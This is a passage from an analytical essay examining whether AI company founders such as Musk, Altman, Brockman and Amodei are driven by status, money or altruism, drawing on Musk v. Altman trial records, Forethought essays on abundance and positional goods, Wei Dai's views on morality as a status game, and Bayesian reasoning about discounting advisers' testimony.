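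Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Karpf doubts these evaluators would be much of a check, because poorly paid evaluators with desks at Anthropic would soon want jobs there. He also thinks such monitoring works only when a government enforces it. In November, Amodei proposed making evaluators a legal requirement, which answers part of this objection. But the law would burden Anthropic less than it would burden its rivals, since Anthropic already has evaluators.

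He also said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that he still thought a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. His November proposals include speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over AI research. Such limits could set back the leading company the most, because it may have the AI systems that are best at this research. They could also protect its lead by keeping everyone else from catching up. We would learn more about the company's motives if it still supported the limits after a rival had overtaken it.

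## What do the records of AI company founders show about their motives?

Executives who call for slower AI development know that governments, customers and employees are listening. Founders' private messages to each other are better evidence of what they wanted, and a lawsuit has made an unusual number of them public. In 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI with the engineer Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Musk gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a business without his knowledge.

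### Fear of a rival's AGI

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." A month later, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

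Altman may well have believed this argument, which is the usual altruistic case for building AGI first. His proposal also made him one of five people who would decide hard questions on behalf of humanity. He did suggest some limits on self-interest. The researchers' financial rewards wouldn't depend on what they built, and whoever ran the team probably wouldn't sit on the governing board. Altman later held both positions.

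Musk's fear of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seems real. In a 2016 email about salaries, he told Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." He was arguing for higher pay to attract researchers, which gave him some reason to exaggerate, but he was writing to people who already agreed with him. He also warned that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", which sounds more like someone who hates losing. The two motives are hard to separate because he feared what a rival might do if it won.

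The founders were less attached to openness than OpenAI's name suggested. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered, "Yup". Yet he later told the court that he had donated on condition that OpenAI remain open source and nonprofit, according to the judge's pretrial ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

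### Who would be in charge?

By 2017 the founders believed that AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than they could raise in donations, and they began to plan a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published their emails about the plan to support its side of the case. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported that he seemed immovable about owning 50 to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence, his "min comfort level". He added that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited to join opposed them.

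But Musk's plan to give up control had a weakness. He would have had the right to appoint four of the first seven directors, and each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his appointees could therefore have blocked a new director.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", warning Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but they had concluded from the negotiation that control was extremely important to him. For example, he had said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. They reminded him that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, and said they shouldn't build a company in which he could become a dictator.

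Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said the others could leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup."

At the trial in 2026, Musk said he had wanted control only temporarily. He testified that "initial control would make sense" in a for-profit company if he was putting up most of the money, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. Altman told jurors that Musk had first suggested holding 90% of the equity himself and had always wanted a majority, DW reported. Altman also said he didn't expect Musk to give up control because, in Altman's experience, leaders of successful startups rarely do, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

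Altman also described a "hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. According to Altman's account in ABC7 News, Musk also said he hadn't thought about it much, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a plan.

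An investor who pays for nearly everything often asks for control, whatever his motives. The remark about needing people to know who was in charge is more revealing, since a person can direct a company without the public knowing. But it comes from colleagues who were resisting his terms. Other private notes suggest that he cared less about titles. In November, Brockman recorded Musk saying he would happily give new donors any fancy title and "diminish my own title" if that would help OpenAI raise money.

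### Money, titles and a powerful man's opinion

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. They wrote that his stated reasons had changed, and they wondered whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a report that Altman secretly agreed with them to resign in certain circumstances in return for the title. If the report is right, he wanted the job enough to accept that condition. But the job offers power, prestige and a chance to steer the company towards safety, so we can't tell which of these attracted him.

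Sutskever and Brockman also criticised themselves. They said they had let the hope of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pushed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. They had kept quiet partly because they were afraid of losing the two men as partners or "having you think less of us". They had barely considered what success would mean for the world because doing so seemed "so hubristic".

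This is the closest thing in the record to the mechanism Dai describes. Two people who cared about the future overlooked a risk of dictatorship for a while, partly because they wanted money and someone else's good opinion. They later raised it, knowing they might lose their main donor.

Brockman was blunter in his private journal, where he wrote in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same entry, he worried that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. In November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". According to Local News Matters, Musk's lawyer pressed him at the trial about his $30 billion fortune.

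The two sides disagree about what else the journal proves. Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (by "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a public purpose). He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers read these entries as evidence of a secret plan to deceive him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Musk was demanding a commitment on his own terms, and that Brockman never agreed to it because he thought it would be dishonest to agree and later back out.

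Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, which was enough to send the claim to trial. Brockman had told Zilis he would like to keep the nonprofit structure, which fits poorly with OpenAI's reading. But he also wrote in his diary that a theft would be wrong, and someone planning one with an easy conscience wouldn't usually write that.

OpenAI's longer extracts also include a line that doesn't help its case. After Musk predicted that nobody would donate the billions they needed, Brockman wrote that by succeeding they would have "shown him that we can outperform him even at something he's great at." The line expresses a competitive wish for status, and Brockman had no reason to expect anyone else to read it. It isn't clear how much that wish affected what he did.

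Musk, too, wanted money for more than personal wealth. OpenAI says he told the others that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he later turned down an offer of OpenAI shares, which he said "felt like a bribe". Refusing the shares meant giving up money, which is evidence against a simple desire for wealth but not against a desire to be remembered for settling another planet.

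### What the trial settled

The trial tested the founders' honesty more than their concern for humanity. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that the judge told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity because she didn't want the case to become a trial about safety. Jurors therefore heard little about whether either man's fears were well founded.

Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, testified that the board had fired Altman in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to its oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said that Altman had undermined her and didn't always tell the truth, though she also recalled Musk "creating chaos", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising'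 OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman denied being dishonest. Resisting a board could be a sign that someone wants power, but an executive who sincerely thought the board was about to make a terrible mistake might resist it too.

Musk's team argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers attributed the lawsuit to sour grapes and a wish to damage a competitor. Musk now had his own AI company, xAI. When asked why xAI wasn't a charity, he said that for-profit companies can benefit society, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. His answer is consistent with his claim that the wrong was converting a charity, not making a profit, but it makes it harder to believe that he objected to commercial AI on principle.

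On 18 May 2026 the jury deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) adds that the jurors never got to the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether anyone broke a promise to him, or why.

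### Giving up money and keeping control

Founders' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their statements about each other. When OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, they gave up the chance to own what might become the most valuable company in the world. In 2019 they reversed much of that sacrifice by creating a for-profit subsidiary, to which OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed. Altman told Musk that investors in the subsidiary "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their returns was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in what was left only after they reached that cap. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap.

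In 2022 Altman sent Microsoft, by then OpenAI's biggest backer, a plan that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The nonprofit still formally controls the company and owns a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. But formal control proved weak when the board fired Altman. Employees protested, he returned within five days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

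We would expect all these changes from a company that needs enormous amounts of capital to keep up with Google. They are also consistent with founders who want to be rich, and with altruists who think the world is safer if OpenAI stays in front. The 2022 plan is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony that no one person should control AGI, because it would have weakened the body that could overrule him. But its stated purpose was to reduce the legal risk that a charity would be serving private interests.

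Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic, which has tried to separate wealth from control. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public leaves ordinary shareholders with almost no say. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share that the founders hold through their own company carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing any of that voting power.

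Suppose a founder's stake is worth $10 billion. Keeping the pledge would cost her $8 billion, which is hard to explain if she mainly wants money, though she would still be very rich. She would give up no control, and giving away so much could win her great admiration. The pledge is therefore good evidence against greed, at least once the founders have carried it out, but very weak evidence against a wish for power or status.

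The trust is a better sign that the founders accept limits on their power, because they can't choose most of the directors. Their control also ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so no single founder can keep it alone. But the founders hold a majority of most other votes, and the trust's powers can change. We would learn most if the trust's directors stopped the founders from doing something they badly wanted to do. Until then, the structure is about equally consistent with founders who like power and founders who fear that shareholders would make them careless.

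Anthropic's founders also helped create the race they now want to slow. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj draws on the journalist Karen Hao's account that Dario Amodei, while at OpenAI, wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for one language model, though many colleagues were sceptical. henryaj admits that someone else might have done it anyway. Amodei may have been ambitious, or he may have thought that careful people should be the first to find out what large models could do. Before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic released Claude only as a private preview, passing up a chance to become famous first.

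### Dai and Ngo on Altman and Musk

In a 2025 exchange of comments, Dai and Ngo disagreed about why Altman and Musk act as they do. Ngo had called them extreme psychological outliers whose trust issues and neuroses made their work on AI destructive. Dai thought both men were successfully playing a game for power and status, and saw no need to bring in mental health. In his view, their distrust of Google and of each other was a cover for wanting to be the hero who saves the world, which was itself a cover for grabbing power and status.

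Ngo agreed that the founders wanted to be heroes but thought Dai should have looked further into why. He believes that people with an extremely strong urge to change the world usually have deep trouble regulating their emotions, and that fear drives them to seek status. He wasn't rejecting Dai's evolutionary explanation, since fear could be the feeling that makes people compete for rank, just as hunger makes them eat. If so, a man who panics when a rival is ahead and relaxes only when he is in charge fits both theories.

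Musk's private emails fit Ngo's theory quite well. He was distressed about DeepMind, spoke of a minimum "comfort level" of influence and, according to OpenAI, said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it. But Ngo would need more evidence to show emotional dysregulation, because extreme stress was a sensible response if Musk had good reason to think a rival might soon rule the world. Fear of a rival doesn't explain, though, why he would need everyone to know he was in charge.

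Dai's theory explains that detail better, and Brockman's wish to outperform Musk shows that at least one founder was competing for status. But Dai's theory is very hard to test, because it proposes one hidden motive behind another. Musk's private distress counts against the idea that he was knowingly lying about Google, but he would feel the same sincere distress if his concern were unconsciously covering another motive.

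Two simpler explanations deserve as much attention. The first is that each founder sincerely believed AGI would be safer under their own control. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when they weren't obvious to others. Someone who believes this about himself could demand control out of real concern for humanity. The founders saw the danger of concentrated power more readily in other people's hands than in their own. Musk worried about Hassabis, and Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk. In February 2023, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had made sure nobody was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman texts Elon Musk* (2026). Nine months later, OpenAI's board fired Altman, partly for resisting its oversight.

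The other explanation is commercial pressure. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two years later, the founders moved towards a for-profit company because of the price of computers. Commercial pressure explains the timing of OpenAI's changes better than the founders' personalities do, since those presumably didn't change in 2017. It doesn't explain why they wanted to build AGI, or why they argued so much about who would be chief executive.

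The records best support the conclusion that several of these motives operated together. Musk seems to have both feared DeepMind and wanted control. Brockman wanted to do right by the mission, become a billionaire and prove Musk wrong. The evidence about Altman is weaker because much of it is other people's suspicion.

### What the documents leave out

The founders' emails became public because people who wanted to win a lawsuit chose them. Musk's lawyers told the court he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In OpenAI's fuller notes of that call, he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a corporation. OpenAI also chose which pages to publish for its own reasons. Both sides looked for lines that made the other seem greedy or domineering, and neither had much reason to include routine messages in which someone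 acted well.

We have no comparable record for Anthropic's founders because nobody has forced them to hand over their diaries. OpenAI's founders may look worse only because we have read their private thoughts. Even with complete records, we couldn't tell how much each motive mattered. Brockman's journal shows that he thought about making a billion dollars, but not that he would have chosen differently if he could have earned only an engineer's salary.

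Founders are also a poor sample of the people who work on AI safety. Starting a company to build AGI takes unusual confidence and a willingness to hold a lot of power, and people who lacked either don't appear in the court exhibits. Some of them presumably read the same warnings in 2015 and took jobs checking other people's research.

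## Would competition for status continue in a far richer future?

If AI made everyone millions of times richer, anyone who wanted to build a city on Mars, as Elon Musk does, might be able to afford one, and people might have much less to fight about. Competition for status would then be a temporary problem, dangerous mainly while people decide how to build AGI.

### Enough for everyone

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Better Futures* series for the research organisation Forethought, sets out an argument that greater wealth could make people's spending more altruistic. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants. Selfish wants tend to run out quickly, since a second house adds less to your life than the first and a tenth adds almost nothing. Altruistic wants run out more slowly, because curing the millionth sick child does as much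 good as curing the first. So as people get richer, they should spend more of each extra dollar on others, and someone with even a weak wish to do good might end up spending nearly everything on it.

People with different values could also share the universe. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar world, and a minority want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get almost everything they wanted. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* makes the related argument that the universe is big and people's non-moral wants mostly concern how their own lives go.

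Forethought accepts only part of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants may also never run out. A person might value 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies the way other people collect stamps. *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the series, concludes that the future could fall far short of its potential even if everyone alive today got most of what they selfishly want.

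Forethought also mentions people who want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Two rivals who both want this can't both succeed, however many galaxies there are. People who want copies of themselves are easier to satisfy, because they can split the available galaxies and each be fairly happy.

### How much does growth help if people compare themselves?

The degree of positionality, γ, gives a rough answer. Taking the logarithm of the valuation that economists used in their surveys gives a person's utility as

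ln x − γ ln m

where x is what she has and m is what others have on average. If everyone's wealth grows by a factor of G, her utility becomes

ln(Gx) − γ ln(Gm) = ln x − γ ln m + (1 − γ) ln G

so growth adds (1 − γ) ln G. If γ is 0, she gets the full benefit. If γ is 1, growth adds nothing, even if everyone becomes a billion times richer.

The Costa Rican students had an average γ of 0.45 for income. For someone with that γ, a millionfold rise in everybody's wealth is worth as much as becoming about 2,000 times richer while everyone else stays the same. But if her wealth rose only 500-fold while other people's rose a millionfold, she would feel no better off than before. An uneven boom could therefore leave many people dissatisfied in a world without poverty.

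These numbers are weak evidence, because nobody knows whether γ stays the same when wealth grows a millionfold. Taken literally, the formula also implies that equal growth for all would make the students with a γ above 1 worse off. That result probably reflects how they answered the survey more than what would make them miserable.

One reason to expect γ to rise is that people who already have enough food, medicine and space may mostly want positional goods. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced that term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he made a similar argument. A richer country can produce more washing machines, but not more top jobs or more quiet houses beside the same lake. Richer people compete harder for these things, and much of the extra effort cancels out, which Hirsch compared to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. For example, if every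 applicant for a job spends two more years at university, the same number get hired.

Some of Hirsch's examples involve no wish to outrank anyone. A hermit might want the house by the lake just for the view. This kind of scarcity would survive even in a society without envy, because there is only one Earth. If people always spent a tenth of their wealth on homes here, a millionfold rise in wealth would raise the price of those homes a millionfold, and the same people would live in them. Trade could ease this kind of scarcity, though it can't let two rivals both come first. Forethought points out that some groups may care specially about our own solar system while others don't mind where their resources are, so someone might gladly trade a home on Earth for a galaxy elsewhere.

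In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where technology can do almost everything better than people can. He considers the desire for relative standing as a reason people might keep working hard however rich they became. But if machines did every job better, hard work would no longer help anyone get ahead, and people who wanted to be ahead would have to compete in some other way.

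### Could the contests become harmless?

Even if competition for status never ends, it may do little damage if the contests use few resources and hurt nobody. For example, a chess tournament has winners and losers, as a war does, but without the deaths and destruction.

A rich society could have far more groups in which to rank high. If ten billion people each belonged to ten groups of fifty, there would be two billion first places, one for every five people. But wealth can't create more attention from other people, because people can't, on average, receive more attention than they give. Everyone could have the sincere respect of fifty people who know them well, but they couldn't all be famous.

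Games let people compete for status with few resources, and losers give up only a little time and perhaps some pride. Bostrom suggests that people in a solved world could give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they agree to the rules of a game. People still play chess seriously, decades after computers overtook the best human players. Rules can also stop contestants from spending more and more to win, as when a sailing race requires identical boats. Art has no such rules, so if size impressed audiences most, artists might use up galaxies to make larger works.

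Rivals could also agree to compete less. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. They value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and don't value simulations of anyone else. A galaxy of happy civilisations is worth 1 to each person, wherever it is. If they act separately, each person fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves and gets 1,000. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, then without becoming any less selfish, each gets 1,000,000.

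To adapt the example to status, suppose people want shrines to themselves instead of copies, and care only about how many they have compared with the average. If everyone turns half of their shrines into happy civilisations, nobody's relative position changes, and everyone gains something they value a little. People can therefore lose less by giving up a status contest together than by giving up a pleasure together, because much of what they give up only helped them keep up with each other.

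Keeping such a deal would be difficult. Anyone who secretly went on building shrines would pull ahead. Forethought thinks it would be surprisingly hard to stop people from benefiting while others pay, even if superintelligent AI wrote the contracts. It hopes instead for governments that tax people and spend the money on goals they vote for. The deal also needs many participants. If one dictator owned all the galaxies, nobody could offer him anything for giving up his shrines. And people may not respond to a good bargain. They seldom give a much larger share of their income to charity after learning that it does far more good than they thought. If they always spent the same share of their wealth on shared goals, the deal wouldn't change how much they spent on them.

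Some people would gladly stop caring about rank if they could, but others would have no reason to. Bostrom expects people with mature technology to be able to reshape their own minds, so they could remove envy. But a sprinter who wants to win a race has no reason to take a pill that makes her content with fifth place, because she wants to win rather than to feel content. She might take it if all her rivals took it too, or if she already thought her ambition was ruining her life.

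If you couldn't win enough real admiration, you could also create simulated admirers. But if respect is what people give to those who seem useful to them, you learn nothing about yourself from the praise of a mind built to praise you whatever you do. You could make yourself forget where your admirers came from, though many people would hate to be deceived like that. Or you could create independent minds, but they might want admirers of their own, and some might despise you.

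### Wanting other people to be lower

Some people want subordinates more than they want admirers. Abundance would not weaken that wish, and could make it much easier to satisfy. Forethought warns that people could create digital servants with poor or even bad lives and design them never to complain. Even if such servants sincerely enjoyed their servitude, it might still be wrong to create them.

People who are relaxed about inequality after AGI often argue that the powerful would need to give away only a tiny part of their wealth for everyone else to live splendidly. But powerful people have other mild urges besides charity, and someone who could fund a paradise with a billionth of his wealth could use another billionth to fund a place where he humiliates people. Cruel regimes have often been far crueler than they needed to be to stay in power. However, rich countries today feed and house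 many people whose work they don't need, including prisoners, so powerful people don't always abuse those who have become useless to them.

The research on positionality doesn't show how common the wish for subordinates is. People who chose to be ahead of others in the status survey accepted a world where everyone else had less respect, but they may have taken no pleasure in that. Even a rare wish could matter a great deal if a few of the people who had it controlled whole galaxies. Servants without feelings might satisfy someone who merely enjoyed giving orders, but they would not satisfy someone who wanted real suffering or submission.

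Agreements could make matters worse if enough people shared a cruel goal. Forethought's examples of what groups might fund together include sadism and excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Deals also create an opportunity for threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over some resources. If suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness, or counts for more, carrying out a few such threats could cancel much of the good in a rich future. Forethought therefore thinks we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

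### If morality is partly a status game

Dai thinks that morality is itself in large part a status game, which would make it hard to tell wanting status apart from wanting what is good. If he is right, even the altruistic half of the abundance argument is weaker, because extra wealth spent on moral causes could go toward competing for moral status.

In the essay "Morality is Scary" (2021), Dai argues that many alignment researchers assume people are unsure what they value and want to find out by careful reasoning. He thinks this describes moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but few others. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he suggests that most people take their moral rules from a group and win respect by following them. What counts as good then depends on what the group rewards, and groups have rewarded both generosity and the persecution of heretics.

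Many longtermists hope that humanity will take time, perhaps with help from AI, to work out what is good before deciding what to do with the galaxies. Dai argues that this plan could fail because people who use morality to compete might use the extra time and intelligence to compete better, with each group trying to look more devout or righteous than the next. Nothing would necessarily correct their mistakes, and they could then impose the resulting values on much of the universe. He wrote that part of him fears many of the futures in which we solve alignment more than one in which an AI wipes out life.

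In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai describes a modest alternative of keeping humanity's options open until we know how best to use them. He thinks it hasn't caught on because the vast majority of people don't care about working out what is right through careful philosophy, and are busy with status games about other things. When others proposed organising public debate so that better arguments win, he replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He added that people tend to ignore the role of status in morality because talking about it is bad for their own status.

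One objection is that most people sincerely hold the values they were raised with. A woman who learned as a child that stealing is wrong would leave a lost wallet alone even on an empty street, with nobody to impress. Dai could reply that the wish for respect explains how groups came to have their values, even if it no longer drives each member. But groups change their values for other reasons too. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, that God wanted an end to polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, and presumably they are sincere. Social pressure can therefore produce sincere beliefs, but here it came more from a government's power than from anyone's wish for admiration.

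The objection implies that most people aren't hypocrites, but the plan for collective reflection could fail even without competition for status, because people who are sincerely attached to the values they grew up with may not want to reconsider them. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of open-ended moral reflection confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or dislike the person it might turn them into. Dai's pessimism may therefore be justified even if he exaggerates how much of morality is a status game.

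AI systems that don't want status could perhaps do the reflecting for us. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein discussed with Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast whether selfish wants would run out after AGI. He believes locking in today's human values would be a catastrophe, and he favours building AIs that we trust to do moral philosophy. Dai worries that AI could become good at making bad ideas sound convincing before it becomes good at philosophy, and that it might give different people very different answers. Somebody would also have to choose which AI to trust. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and groups competing for moral standing might pick their AIs the same way.

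### Are some people more real than others?

In 2026 Dai proposed an unusual reason why status contests might not be zero-sum. Some philosophers and physicists think people could differ in "measure", the weight their experience has in reality. For example, if we live in computer simulations, a person simulated twice might have twice the measure of a person simulated once.

Suppose A has a measure of 2 and B has a measure of 1, and they compete for a promotion that is worth +10 to the winner and −10 to the loser. Weighted by measure, the total is 2 × 10 − 1 × 10 = +10 if A wins and 1 × 10 − 2 × 10 = −10 if B wins. Dai concludes that a person's moral side could sometimes approve of a contest that looks zero-sum. But if both are equally likely to win, the average is zero, so the argument supports competing only for someone who has reason to think they are the more real of the two.

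One reader jokingly argued that everybody has such a reason. If one of Alice and Bob has 95% of the world's measure and the other has 5%, and you find yourself being Alice, then Alice probably has the 95%. By this reasoning you should steal Bob's pie, and Bob could use the same argument to steal it back.

The same reader's serious objection was that two people who interact are parts of one process and should normally have the same measure within it. If simulators run Musk a thousand times, each time talking to a different person, his total measure is a thousand times that of any one of them. But if he takes 10 units of status from the other person in every run, he gains 10,000 in all and they lose 10,000, so the contest is still zero-sum. Dai's argument requires two people in the same conversation to have different measures. That might be possible if one of them were an AI with little or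 no experience, but it is hard to see how it could be true of two humans with similar brains.

Dai also gave a more ordinary reason for tolerating some competition: the desire for status is one of a person's values and should be satisfied when doing so does little harm to the person's other values. Status contests can also benefit people overall without exotic physics, because people care about different things. A woman who cares most about chess may gain more from winning her club's title than her opponent loses, if he would rather have the best garden in the street.

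## Does a status motive count against a proposal?

Suppose a researcher admits that she wrote her alignment plan mainly to become famous. Her motive doesn't affect how well the plan will work. But it matters a good deal if she also asks us to trust her estimate that the plan probably won't end in disaster.

### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry pointed this out when Western countries later considered similar bans. But Hitler's hatred of smoking doesn't matter, because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

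Accepting a claim because of its origin can be just as mistaken. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that voters won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign contributions instead, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make her right. Similarly, a founder who gives up a fortune for a plan is probably sincere, but the plan could still be terrible.

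In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a related mistake, which is to explain a person's error psychologically without first checking that it is an error. A man's belief that he has a lot of money in the bank may be wishful thinking, but you have to find out by doing the sums, not by studying his psychology. If his total is wrong, you can then ask why he got it wrong. Lewis named the mistake after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father correctly argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

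Boudry thinks that warnings about the genetic fallacy go too far, because we often can't check a claim directly. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking the claim seriously, even though the CIA could still be listening. But Klement points out that coming from an unreliable source doesn't make a belief likely to be false. A magic eight-ball, for example, is a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, and it is right about half the time.

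A status motive can be a reason to discount a researcher's praise for her plan without being evidence against the plan. If a friend says he is being wiretapped and you then learn that he has delusions, you go back to the tiny probability you would have given a wiretap if he had said nothing. Similarly, if you learn that a researcher would have praised her plan whether it was good or bad, you go back to what you thought of such plans before she spoke. Her motive would count against the plan itself only if people like her were more likely to praise bad plans than good ones.

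### When we have to take someone's word

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. "I have studied this plan for a year and it's safe" is an example of testimony. Facts about a person can affect how much weight her testimony deserves, but they don't affect the logic of her argument.

Suppose a foundation has 200 plans that it can't check, 100 good and 100 bad. Its adviser endorses 90 of the good ones. If she has nothing to gain, she also endorses 20 of the bad ones by mistake. Of the 110 plans she endorses, 90 are good, so her endorsement raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 82%. If she hopes to share the credit, she might endorse 70 of the bad ones. Then 90 of the 160 plans she endorses are good, and her endorsement raises the chance only to 56%.

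In general, if a plan has a prior chance p of being good, and the adviser endorses a share g of good plans and b of bad ones, the chance after an endorsement is

p × g ÷ (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

The motive matters only if it changes g or b. If the wish for credit makes the adviser endorse 25 bad plans instead of 20, her endorsement still raises the chance to 78%, and the foundation would lose little by ignoring her motive. Nobody has measured how much a wish for credit changes the advice of people in AI safety, so the 70 in the example could be much too high or too low.

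The foundation often won't know what the adviser wants. If it thinks she is equally likely to be disinterested or seeking credit, it should expect her to endorse 45 of the 100 bad plans, and her endorsement raises the chance that a plan is good to 67%.

It takes six credit-seeking advisers, each judging independently, to provide as much evidence as one disinterested adviser. But colleagues who admire one another are unlikely to judge independently, especially if they pick up each other's overconfidence, as the students did when they guessed strangers' personalities.

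An adviser's refusal to endorse a plan can be more informative when she had something to gain from it. Suppose the wish for credit makes her endorse 99 of 100 good plans and 70 of 100 bad ones. Only one of the 31 plans she rejects is good, so her rejection lowers the chance that a plan is good to about 3%. A rejection by the disinterested adviser lowers it to 11%.

The adviser's endorsement would count against a plan only if she endorsed more than 90 of the bad plans while still endorsing 90 of the good ones. This could happen if her audience admired ambitious plans and the most ambitious plans were usually the most dangerous. But even if she endorsed 95 of the bad plans, her endorsement would lower the chance that a plan is good only from 50% to 49%.

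### When we can check the argument

Someone who can check the whole argument doesn't need to discount it for the motives of the person who made it. Yudkowsky explains why in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that hold up, the geologist has at most a small advantage. In symbols,

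P(claim is true | argument, speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

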